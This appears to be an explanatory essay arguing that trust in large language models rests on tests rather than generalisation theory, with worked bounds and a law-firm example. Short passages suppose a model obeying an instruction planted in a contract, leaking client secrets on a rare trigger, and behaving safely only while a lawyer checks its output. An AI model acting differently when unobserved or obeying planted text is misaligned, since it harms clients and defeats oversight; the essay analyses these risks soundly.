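# Why trust in large language models rests on empirical evidence rather than formal theory

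## What would justify trusting a language model on cases nobody has checked?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. The rules it follows come from training on a very large body of text, not from a programmer. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a program trained on examples will also do well on cases outside the training data, which researchers call *generalisation*. The theory gives guarantees for some simple systems. Many researchers hold that it gives no usable guarantees for large language models, and that people who trust these models therefore do so because of tests and past behaviour.

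Suppose a law firm has had a model summarise 1,000 contracts, and lawyers have checked each summary against its contract and found all 1,000 correct. Nobody has time to read the next contract, and a partner wants to act on the model's summary of it. What would justify her in doing so?

Suppose someone has checked a language model's summaries of a thousand contracts, found them accurate, and wants to trust its summary of the next one without checking it. She needs a reason to think that the results for those contracts apply to the new one. The reason might be that the new contract is the same sort of document as the rest, but this would not hold if it were a ship charter under foreign law and the others were office leases. She might instead argue that the developer's training method reliably produces good summarisers, in which case she hardly needed the thousand checks. Philosophers use the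 word *warrant* for whatever makes it reasonable to rely on a claim one has not checked.

### How the model produces a summary

The model works with *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the text starts with a contract and a request to summarise it, this process produces a summary. In *Benchmarking Culture*, the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2026) says that language models are just next-token predictors, a description some people find belittling, and that this is the fascinating thing about them. He adds that the products companies sell contain much more than the language model.

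Training comes in two stages. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over a huge collection of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows. The *loss* measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and rises without limit as the probability falls towards zero. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, so that the average loss falls. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) works through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Blind guessing gives a loss of about 11 per token, while a trained model has a loss of around 2. A loss of 2 means that the model gives the actual next token a probability of roughly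 one in seven, averaged on the logarithmic scale, compared with one in 50,000 for guessing.

In *post-training*, which follows pretraining, developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, until it responds to requests instead of just continuing text. Both stages contribute to a model's ability to summarise contracts well, but the pretraining loss measures only the first. A law firm needs to know how good the summaries are, and the loss measures how well the model predicts the next word of text such as a web page.

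### Training data and held-out data

Learning theory simplifies this by assuming that training examples are drawn one at a time from a *distribution*, the probabilities with which different inputs occur. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, describes the usual assumption that the examples are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., meaning that each is a separate draw from the same unchanging distribution. Anyone who has the training examples can compute the model's error on them. The goal, though, is to know its expected error over the whole distribution, which nobody can compute because nobody has the whole distribution.

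The i.i.d. assumption is strong, and tokens don't satisfy it because words in a text depend on one another, as Finzi and colleagues point out. Contracts may not satisfy it either, because a firm can get thirty near-identical leases from one client in March and none in April. Even the weaker assumption that training examples and later cases share one distribution often fails in real use, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep-learning theory. It can fail even when the task stays the same.

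Low error on the training data is not enough to justify trusting a model on new cases, because a flexible enough model can memorise the training examples. Grote, Genin and Sullivan give the extreme case in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. A deep neural network (the family of programs that includes language models) trained on pure noise will fit its training examples very well but fail on new ones, since there was nothing to learn. Practitioners therefore train the model on one part of the data and use the other, *held-out* part only to measure its performance.

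Grote and colleagues stress how much discipline it takes to test on held-out data. Once a test set has helped anyone choose between models, it gives an inflated estimate of the chosen model's performance, so strictly speaking one can use it only once. If the firm had tried twenty models on the same 1,000 contracts and kept the one with the best score, a perfect score would be weaker evidence that the model will do well on new contracts. Holding data back also leaves fewer examples for training.

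### Two kinds of warrant

The partner's two possible answers, the thousand checks and the developer's method, correspond to two kinds of guarantee that Grote and colleagues distinguish.

The justification for trusting a model on unchecked cases can come from its *training procedure* or from a *record* of its behavior. In the first case, a theorem limits how far the model's error on new cases is likely to exceed its error on the training data. The limit depends on the number of training examples and the richness of the *hypothesis class*, the set of all functions the procedure could have produced. If such a theorem applied and its limit were low enough to be useful, the developer could judge the model's quality from the training run, before any test. In the second case, the record shows how the finished model behaved on cases that played no part in producing it. Such a record is useful however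 the model was made, and a firm could compile the same kind of record for a human clerk.

Both formal and empirical trust can use mathematics. If the test cases are drawn at random and nobody changes the model between testing and use, standard statistics can bound how far its success rate on the test is likely to be from its true success rate. The two kinds of trust differ in whether the mathematics starts from how the model learned or from what it did.

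A track record applies only to the model that produced it. When the vendor replaces that model with a new version, the thousand checked summaries are evidence about a product the firm no longer uses. A guarantee from the training procedure would cover the new version as soon as training ended, provided the procedure still met the theorem's conditions.

Neither kind of warrant is about contract 1,001 in particular. Sterkenburg points out that the guarantees of learning theory concern what will probably happen, as judged before the sample is drawn. They entitle us to call the method reliable, but they strictly imply nothing about the model from a particular training run except that a reliable method produced it. Tests have the same limitation, since a sample can always be unrepresentative and the theorem makes this improbable only before the sample is drawn. Both kinds of warrant also cover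 only further draws from the same distribution, so neither applies if the thousand contracts were leases and her new document is a ship charter.

### Trusting what it can do and trusting what it will do

Besides trusting that the model can summarise contract 1,001, the firm trusts it not to do certain things, such as pass confidential terms to an outsider or soften a clause because someone planted an instruction in the document. Evidence for the first kind of trust may be poor evidence for the second. The firm may accept a summariser that errs once in 500 contracts, because it can plan for mistakes. Leaking client secrets at the same rate would be much harder to accept, and a leak may depend on a rare trigger that an ordinary sample of contracts does not contain.

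Good conduct is also harder to write down as a target. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that developers use in training. It adds that the field has no general theory relating the two that would give useful guarantees. It proposes treating this gap as another generalisation problem and testing models on held-out *proxies* as well as held-out examples.

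*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, says that empirical evaluations can only show that failures exist. This is true in that evaluations can't prove a model never does something, but it is too strong about failure rates, because a long record without failures is some evidence that the rate is low.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) raises a more awkward problem, adapted from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. For any condition that holds throughout training but stops holding in use, we can define "saferous" as safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in training was then also saferous, so the training data fit both patterns equally well. The same goes for a record of tests. At the law firm, the condition could be that a lawyer checks the summary, which was true for all 1,000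 contracts and is false for the first time with contract 1,001.

This is a point of logic, not evidence that any actual model has such a disposition. The same puzzle arises for competence, since a model could be accurate on leases but wrong on charters. Still, a thousand checked successes cannot show how the model behaves on unchecked cases unless we assume something about which of the two patterns training is more likely to produce.

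### The argument in five steps

In practice, people judge a model by its past performance. Recht writes that "machine learning as a discipline has no foundation beyond evaluation," and adds that he means this as a description, not a norm. He argues that machine learning is prediction from examples with as few other assumptions as possible, and that nobody who has read David Hume, the eighteenth-century sceptic about induction, will expect a formal proof that the predictions hold up on new examples. Researchers instead convince themselves by evaluation, which he defines as measuring the difference between what people said they expected of a system and how it performs, and they have built an engineering discipline on it.

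Learning theory contains formal proofs about new examples, but they rest on assumptions, such as i.i.d. sampling, that no proof can establish.

Sterkenburg makes a similar remark, although his paper defends the theory. He argues that its guarantees give a real, if qualified, justification for a learning method, but concedes that practitioners justify their models less by the algorithm's formal properties than by the trained model's performance, starting with its performance on a separate test set. He does think one theoretical lesson will always stand: a learning algorithm must have built-in preferences among hypotheses, and does well only where those preferences suit the problem. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about theory than either, but they also write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that it plays little role in day-to-day practice.

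Companies present their models using results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) counts 231 different benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025, mostly in press releases and blog posts. Such results might once have appeared in a peer-reviewed paper.

All of that describes a habit. The case that the habit is *forced* on us needs an argument, which goes roughly like this:

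1. Anyone who relies on a model in cases nobody has checked needs a warrant for doing so.
2. Learning theory was built to supply such a warrant from the training procedure.
3. For large language models, it supplies none that is usable.
4. So the warrant has to be empirical: a record of tests and observed behaviour.
5. The empirical warrant has weaknesses of its own.

Almost everyone agrees that relying on a model needs some justification, but people disagree about how deep it has to go. Sterkenburg sides with philosophers who give up on ultimate justification and ask how to improve the beliefs one already has. On that view, the partner may start from what she takes for granted about contracts without having to prove it from nothing.

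Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, credit the learning theory of the 1980s with notable success at explaining why learners do well on new data from the same distribution as their training data. Simon and colleagues credit the classical theories with clean guarantees for simple learning systems. How much the theory ever promised is open to some dispute. The *no-free-lunch* theorems show that every learning algorithm does badly in some possible situations where another does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that people usually take these theorems to mean that nobody can formally justify a learning algorithm. Sterkenburg answers that one can still justify an algorithm relative to one's assumptions.

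Philosophers disagree most over whether empirical evidence can justify trusting a model. Duede argues that past success, whether of deep learning in general or of one specific model, cannot by itself justify believing that a model is reliable. *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (Duran 2023) defends nearly the opposite view, that indicators outside the algorithm, such as validation methods, can justify belief in its output without anybody showing its inner workings. The argument that trust must rest on empirical evidence also assumes that theory and track record are the only possible sources of justification, but one might also examine the model's internal mechanisms. Grote and colleagues call that approach promising but too new to settle questions of reliability in the short term.

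Critics and defenders of benchmarks agree that tests have weaknesses but disagree about how much those weaknesses matter. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that benchmarks shouldn't have worked but did, since practitioners put test sets on the internet when statistical principles called for keeping them locked away. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo thinks the two sides are often describing different uses of the same score, which can guide research without certifying that a model is ready for use.

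The claim that theory supplies nothing usable for language models is the most technical of the five, and it faces the most direct counter-evidence. In its favour, Aaronson and colleagues give two reasons why the classical results fall short for modern deep learning. The hypothesis classes are far too rich for the number of training examples, and the theorems assume that the data in use will have the same distribution as the training data. Against it, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) reports non-vacuous guarantees, meaning ones tight enough to rule out mere guessing, for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. Finzi and colleagues derive guarantees that tighten as models grow. If these results hold up, theory does guarantee something, and the remaining dispute is whether the guarantees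 are usable. They limit a model's average error at predicting the next token of text like its training text, but the partner wants to know about one particular contract.

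## Does classical generalisation theory guarantee anything for a language model?

Classical generalisation theory does guarantee something for a language model. If the training examples are i.i.d., a proof of a few lines gives a valid limit on how far the model's error on new text is likely to exceed its error on the training text. For a model of realistic size, however, this limit is usually too large to rule anything out. The derivation shows that the enormous number of parameters, which is the usual explanation, is only part of the reason.

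### From a fixed function to a trained one

Take a function that nobody built or chose with the help of the examples at hand, and score each of its outputs between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong). Its average score on n examples is its *empirical error*, and its expected score over the whole distribution is its *true error*. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance that the function looks better than it is by a margin of t or more:

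P(true error − empirical error ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Now choose δ, the chance of being misled that one is willing to accept, set the right-hand side equal to it and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the empirical error by less than

√( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For the law firm with its 1,000 checked contracts and a δ of 5%, this comes to 0.039. A clean record would put the true error rate below 3.9%, provided the contracts were a random sample and nobody had used them to build or choose the model. (Hoeffding's inequality uses nothing about the scores except their range. For a record with no errors at all, sharper calculations give a lower figure.)

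This argument fails for a trained model, because training uses the examples to choose the function. Suppose 1,024 programs answer ten yes-or-no questions at random. On average, one of them gets all ten right. If one does, a procedure that keeps the best scorer will select a program whose empirical error is zero and whose true error is one half. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each program separately, but it doesn't apply to the one selected for its score. Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) explains in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that once the function depends on the data, its empirical error is no longer an average of independent terms.

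The repair is the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. If the hypothesis class contains N functions, the chance that any of them looks better than it is by t or more is at most N times exp(−2nt²). Setting that equal to δ gives a margin of

√( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

This holds for all N functions at once, so it holds for whichever one the training procedure returns, however the procedure chose it. Theorists call this property *uniform convergence*. It means that the error measured on the training data is probably close to the error on new data, which Sterkenburg describes with the borrowed phrase "what you see is what you get".

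Choosing the best of N models widens the margin only slightly at first, because the margin depends on the logarithm of N. If the firm had tried twenty models on the same 1,000 contracts and kept the best, its margin would have grown from 3.9 percentage points to 5.5. With a million models, it would have been 9.2.

A language model is a file on a computer. If the file has k bits, there are at most 2^k different models it could have been, so ln N is at most k ln 2 and the limit becomes

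gap ≤ √( (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The bound depends only on the number of functions that training could have returned and the number of independent examples, so it takes no account of grammar, network design or the training algorithm. Its limit on the gap falls below 1, and so starts to exclude some outcomes, once there is roughly one independent example for every three bits in the model file.

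### The numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model

A model at about the scale of Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. For this model, k is 128 billion and k ln 2 is about 89 billion. The term for δ is about 3 at the 5% level, which is negligible by comparison.

Hoeffding's inequality needs a loss with an upper limit, which the logarithmic loss lacks, so let the score be whether the model's top guess for the next token is wrong (or, for a whole document, the fraction of top guesses that are wrong). The calculation also depends on what counts as one independent example. Suppose the tokens came from 10 billion documents of 1,500 tokens each.

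| What counts as one example | n | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A pretraining document | 10 billion | about 2.1 |
| A pretraining token | 15 trillion | about 0.05 |
| A post-training example, with all weights free to change | 100,000 | about 670 |

No error rate can exceed 1, so a bound of 2.1 on the gap is vacuous. It is closer to being informative than one might expect, though, since about 44 billion independent documents would reduce it to 1, and 4.4 trillion would reduce it to 0.1.

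Counting each token as a separate sample would give a respectable guarantee. A model whose top guess was wrong on 40% of the training tokens would be wrong on at most about 45% of new ones. But the words of a text depend on one another, so the 1,500 tokens of one document provide much less information than 1,500 independent draws. The web is also full of copies and templates, so documents are not fully independent either, and the first row of the table is already optimistic.

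The same 8 billion parameters thus give a gap of 2.1 or 0.05, depending on how one counts examples. The bound fails because there are too few independent examples for the number of functions that training could have returned, not because of the parameter count alone. Nobody knows how many independent examples a real training corpus amounts to.

The post-training row is the most discouraging of the three, because post-training shapes how the model answers the partner's request. A gap of 670 is absurd, but it comes from a very pessimistic way of counting. The bound allows for every setting of all 8 billion weights, as if 100,000 examples had chosen the model from scratch. If the developer instead froze the pretrained model, which had never seen those examples, and let post-training set only 180 numbers of 16 bits each, the gap would be about 0.1. Only experiments can show whether 180 numbers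 are enough to turn a text predictor into a good summariser, but the arithmetic shows that a better bound would have to come from limiting how much post-training can change.

### Measuring a class by what it can fit

Counting files is a crude way to measure a class because many files compute the same function. If parameters could take any real value, the count would also be infinite and the bound useless. The classical theory therefore measures a class by its flexibility.

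For yes-or-no classification, the usual measure is the *VC dimension*, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Take a few inputs and consider every way of labelling them yes or no. If the class contains a function for each of those labellings, it *shatters* the inputs. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines dividing a plane can shatter three points but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. The resulting limit, as Sterkenburg gives it, has a familiar shape:

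gap ≤ C √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where C is a fixed constant. The central theorem of the field, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971, makes the connection exact for yes-or-no classification. A class has uniform convergence if its VC dimension is finite, and only then. In the same circumstances, picking the function with the fewest training errors reliably finds something close to the best function in the class.

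A model with few parameters can still have a large VC dimension. The sine curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, yet their VC dimension is infinite, because a curve that oscillates fast enough can match any labelling of suitably placed points. For neural networks, VC dimension does rise with the number of weights, so using it instead of bits doesn't fix the calculation above.

*Rademacher complexity* asks almost the same thing of the actual data. Toss a coin for each of the n inputs to give it a random label of +1 or −1, find the function in the class that agrees best with those labels, and average the agreement over many rounds of coin-tossing:

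R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the random label of input xᵢ and h(xᵢ) is the function's output. The gap is at most 2R plus a small term for sampling error. If a class can match any set of coin tosses, R is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

### Networks that memorise noise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran roughly this coin-tossing exercise on real networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard image classifiers on the result without changing their settings.

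A network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but only 9.78% on test pictures, about what guessing among ten classes gives. Trained on the true labels, the same network again reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test pictures. Both runs left out random cropping and weight decay, two common *regularisers*, which are meant to stop a network from fitting noise. Adding them to the true-label run raised its test score only to 89.05%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network still learned 95.20% of a million random labels.

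The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same network, algorithm and images. The gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with the true labels and 90 with random labels. A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, or on the class and the unlabelled images, must be the same for both runs. Since it must hold for the random labels, it must allow a 90-point gap for the true ones too. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, applied to everything the network can compute, therefore can't explain why the network did well. Zhang and colleagues say the same of *uniform stability*, which measures how much the trained function can change when one example changes, because it too ignores the labels.

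Counting only the functions that training can reach, rather than the vast number the network could represent, does not leave a small, well-behaved set. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, the same training procedure also reached the functions that fit the random labels.

The experiment did not disprove the theorems. A guarantee that holds under every possible distribution requires a model class with limited capacity. These networks don't meet that condition, but they may still do well on the distribution they actually face. The experiment also did not rule out bounds that use the labels or restrict the network further. One of the tested networks, AlexNet, failed to fit the random labels when trained with weight decay.

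### Bounds that grow with more data

Many theorists replaced the size of the class in the bound with measured properties of the trained network, such as how far its weights had moved from their random starting values. A network whose weights have barely moved belongs to a much smaller family than the full class, so the bound should shrink.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, stopping each run once the network classified 99% of its training images correctly by a fixed margin. With m training images, the test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43). But the distance between the initial and final weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and two well-known bounds grew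 at least as fast as m^0.68. Doubling the data cut the test error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by about 60%.

The runs used one image per weight update, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Even so, a bound that gets worse as the network improves is not measuring what makes the network good. Bumps in the networks' raw scores around the training images could have distorted these particular bounds without casting doubt on the method behind them, but *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports no strong evidence for this explanation.

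Nagarajan and Kolter then proved a stronger result for three artificial set-ups, one of them a simple linear classifier. Suppose we narrow the class as far as we legitimately can, keeping only functions that the training algorithm actually returns and whose true error is below some tiny ε. Uniform convergence over the remaining functions still gives a bound of more than 1 − ε on the generalisation gap.

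Uniform convergence can fail even when every remaining function is excellent, because it requires a single training set to be representative for all of them at once. If the gap is nearly 1 and the true error nearly 0, then for a typical training set, some excellent function trained on other data must get nearly all of that set wrong, even though the function trained on the set itself does well. Nagarajan and Kolter describe the learned boundaries as simple on the large scale, with "microscopic complexities" that cause this mismatch between a function's error on the set and its true error.

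Their result shows that uniform convergence, however refined, cannot always explain good performance. The result covers their three set-ups, not every network, and they say that the method may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

### Double descent

The last of these findings concerned a rule of thumb taught in statistics courses. As a model becomes more flexible, its error on new data first falls, because it captures more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit accidents of the sample. In 2019, as Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, Mikhail Belkin and co-workers measured this error for more flexible neural networks, decision trees and ensembles. The error fell and then rose up to the *interpolation threshold*, where the model is just flexible enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that point it fell again, sometimes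 below its earlier minimum.

A linear model shows how this can happen. With as many parameters as data points, typically only one setting of the parameters fits the data perfectly, and it may require large weights. With more parameters than data points, infinitely many settings fit perfectly. Ordinary training (gradient descent from a zero start) finds the one with the smallest weights, and adding parameters can make those weights smaller still.

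Double descent refuted a standard textbook's advice that a model with zero training error will typically generalise poorly. No theorem had stated this. Wilson quotes the advice and also traces the double descent curve back to physicists' papers from 1989 onwards. For several of the methods, though not for deep networks, one group of critics argues that the curve returns to the old U shape under a better measure of flexibility.

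Sterkenburg and colleagues add an argument that doesn't rely on experiments. If 10% of labels are wrong in a way nobody could predict, every function has a true error of at least 10%, but one that fits the training data perfectly has an empirical error of zero. The gap is at least 10 points however much data there is, so no valid bound on it can be lower. They call such bounds vacuous. Under a stricter definition, a bound is vacuous only if it permits random guessing. A 10-point bound would not be vacuous in that sense, but it could never shrink towards zero as a classical bound should.

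All this evidence comes from image classifiers and simpler models that fit their training labels perfectly. Pretrained language models usually don't fit their training data perfectly. The model in the worked example had almost 1,900 training tokens for every parameter, and a typical trained model still has a loss of about 2 per token, so it has not memorised its training text as a whole. Wilson remarks that large language models are in many cases not overparametrised. The experiments explain why researchers lost confidence in bounds based on the size of a class, but they don't show that theory cannot account for pretraining.

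### Does any learning algorithm have a guarantee?

The *no-free-lunch* theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, seem to make all of this irrelevant, because on the usual reading they show that no learning algorithm has more formal justification than any other. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether her oatmeal will be tasty, using only the earlier mornings as evidence. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule, sensible or not, makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, each rule is wrong half the time.

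Giving all eight histories equal weight in the average implicitly treats each morning's oatmeal as a fresh toss of a fair coin, so that the past carries no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Without the equal weights, the equivalence no longer holds, and the more modest lesson is that any rule working from data alone needs some built-in bias.

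Their main reply is that many standard methods take both data and a hypothesis class, which the user supplies to state her assumptions. The theory guarantees that, whichever class she chooses, the method will probably do nearly as well as the best function in it. This guarantee is enough reason to choose the function with the fewest training errors over the one with the most, a preference the no-free-lunch theorems were supposed to rule out.

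The union bound is consistent with this. It holds under every distribution because it limits only the gap between training error and true error, not the true error itself. If no model in the class predicts well, the training error will be high too, and the user can see that learning has failed.

A guarantee relative to a class is useful, but how useful depends on what the class excludes. An analyst who allows only straight lines excludes nearly everything else, so she gets a tight guarantee, though the result it guarantees may be mediocre. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n inputs, each described by d numbers. A class that rich excludes no labelling of a sample that size, so the theory offers correspondingly little. The argument that trust in language models must be empirical can rest on such facts about particular classes,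 but not on the no-free-lunch theorems, which would count equally against fitting a straight line.

### Was there ever a mystery?

Wilson thinks the field drew the wrong lesson from this history. He writes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." He accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail to describe what networks do, but argues that other tools, known for decades, describe it well.

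Wilson first shows that a polynomial can behave in the same odd way as a neural network. His example includes powers of x up to the 150th, and penalises the coefficient of each power twice as heavily as the one before. It fits data with a smooth pattern using mostly low powers, and predicts sensibly, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly. The penalty steers it away from memorising without preventing it. Wilson calls this a *soft inductive bias*, and argues that large networks have one as well. He says that if networks' ability to fit random labels forces us to rethink generalisation, so does this polynomial's ability to fit noise.

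His formal argument changes one step in the union bound. The derivation above shared the permitted risk δ equally among all N functions. Nothing requires equal shares. Give each function h a share P(h) of the risk, fixed before anyone sees the data, with the shares adding up to no more than 1. The same proof then gives

gap ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The size of the class has disappeared. A function with a generous share gets a tight limit however many rivals it has. If functions with short descriptions get the larger shares, the limit depends on how far one can compress the finished model's file. (PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single functions to weighted mixtures of them.)

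A bound of this form can differ between the two CIFAR-10 runs. A file that reproduces random labels in ten classes must in effect store them, which takes about 3.3 bits per picture. With a file of that size, the formula gives a bound of at least 1.07 on the gap, whatever the number of pictures, so the bound is vacuous for the network trained on random labels. The true labels follow a pattern, and a function that captures the pattern may fit in a much smaller file. Wilson cites a 2017 study of handwritten digits in which the bound was non-vacuous for real labels and vacuous for random ones.

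Sterkenburg and colleagues, writing in August 2026, reply that simplicity in the classical theory is a property of a whole class of functions, and that a theorem links it to small gaps without assuming that the world is simple. Wilson and others speak instead of the simplicity of an individual function, which depends on the language used to describe it. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem showing that simple functions predict better, and in their view the word "simplicity" is now used in place of one. They grant that some of the weighted bounds are non-vacuous. But they argue that these bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen shares, which is an assumption about the problem that the bound doesn't supply.

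Wilson partly answers the philosophers' worry about dependence on the choice of programming language. A compiler can translate between languages, and he puts its size at kilobytes at most, which is tiny compared with terabytes of data. Its effect depends on n. A 10-kilobyte compiler is 80,000 bits, which alone would account for a gap of less than 0.002 with 10 billion independent documents, about 0.53 with 100,000 post-training examples, and about 0.74 with the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. Wilson is therefore right that the choice of language hardly matters for pretraining, but it can matter substantially for data sets of the size used in post-training, as the philosophers worried.

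The two sides are answering different questions. Sterkenburg and colleagues want to know why networks generalise, and a bound that is tight whenever the fitted function is compressible doesn't explain why compressible functions fit pictures and text so well. Somebody deciding whether to trust a model doesn't need that explanation. The weighted bound is valid even if the shares don't suit the problem, since badly chosen shares only make it looser, and a developer can find out how loose it is by compressing the trained model and measuring the file. If the file is small enough and the training error low enough, she has a guarantee for new cases from the same distribution without having to assume that the world is simple. For a language model, the guarantee then depends on how small the file can get and how many training examples she can justifiably count as independent, two quantities that the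 classical theory left open.

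## Have newer bounds produced a usable guarantee?

Newer bounds guarantee that some language models will do better than guessing on new data, in a few cases by a wide margin. But most of these bounds apply to a compressed or specially trained version of the model, and a held-out test of modest size gives a tighter guarantee.

In the weighted union bound, the penalty for a trained model depends on its compressed length divided by the number of independent examples. Since 2017, researchers have found ways to compress models much further and to count many more examples.

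### Charging a model for its description

*PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the weighted union bound from single functions to mixtures. The developer's shares P, which she still fixes in advance, are now her *prior*. After training, she chooses a second distribution Q that favours functions which fit the data, and answers each new question with a function drawn at random from Q. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version of the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of Q satisfies

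average true error ≤ average empirical error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

Here KL(Q‖P), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over functions h drawn from Q. It measures how much the data have changed the developer's original preference.

Suppose P gives equal probability to a million functions. If Q puts all its probability on one of them, the penalty in the bound is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. If a thousand of them fit the data equally well and Q is spread evenly over those, the penalty falls to ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Neural networks often tolerate small changes to their weights, so a developer can spread Q over many neighbouring settings and get a much smaller penalty than she would for one exact setting. However, the guarantee then applies to a random draw from Q, not to any single network.

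The compression form is the single-function bound from the previous section, with a share of about 2^(−k) for a function whose description takes k bits. The penalty for choosing that function is about k ln 2, so even for a network with billions of parameters, k is only 8,000 if the network can be rebuilt from a 1,000-byte file. The developer has to choose the code before she sees the data, but anything already in the decoding program adds nothing to k. When she fine-tunes a pretrained model, the decoder can include the pretrained weights, so k counts only the bits needed to describe the change.

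Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy popularised PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks in 2017 by computing non-vacuous ones for randomised networks with many more parameters than training examples. In 2023 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues applied the compression form of these bounds to language model pretraining, treating each document as one example. According to Finzi and colleagues, a non-vacuous bound of this kind requires compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades its performance.

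### From documents to tokens

Lotfi's 2024 paper, the one that reaches LLaMA2-70B, counts tokens instead of documents. Tokens depend on one another, so the proof uses a weaker property than independence. For a function fixed in advance, the text so far determines how likely each possible next token is, and therefore the expected loss. The actual loss will be higher or lower, but the difference averages zero whatever came before. By Azuma's inequality, sums of such differences rarely grow large, so a trillion tokens can count as a trillion observations.

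This solves the problem of counting examples, but it changes what the bound covers. The document version limits the expected loss on a new document, while the token version limits the expected loss if each next token in the training text were redrawn with the text before it unchanged, averaged over all positions. Suppose a lease in the training data reads "the tenant shall pay rent on the first day of each". The bound covers the model's average loss in predicting the next word there and at every other point in the training data. That average doesn't include the passages in the partner's new contract.

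### Compute-optimal models

Finzi and colleagues bound the same tokenwise quantity with a sharper inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. They study *compute-optimal* models, whose size and amount of training text give the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. These models are trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

Their bound covers a *quantised* model, one whose parameters have been rounded so that each takes only a few bits. With N parameters of b bits and D training tokens, the cost of describing the model, per token, is roughly

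C = (N/D) × b × ln 2

The limit on the gap is then the sum of four terms. The first column of figures below is the paper's own example, with 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. The second applies the paper's formula to the 8-billion-parameter model from the previous section, with the same vocabulary and the same figure for the variation in loss.

| Term | What it pays for | 20 tokens per parameter, 3 bits | 1,875 tokens per parameter, 16 bits |
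|---|---|---|---|
| C × ln(vocabulary size) | describing the model | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| √(2C) | capping the worst possible loss | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Σ√C | variation in the loss (Σ ≈ 0.1) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantisation gap | accuracy lost by rounding | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | | about 1.8 | about 0.18 |

A compute-optimal model with a training loss of 2 thus has a guaranteed loss of at most 3.8. This means that the probability it gives the actual next token is at least 1 in 45, as a geometric average. The bound is loose, since the measured average is about 1 in 7, but it is far better than the 1 in 50,000 from blind guessing.

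For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap is about a tenth as large, because developers now train models of that size on far more text than the compute-optimal amount. Finzi and colleagues note that their bounds tighten as the number of parameters per token falls. The bound of 0.18 is close to the measured loss, so theory does provide a guarantee for the pretraining of large language models.

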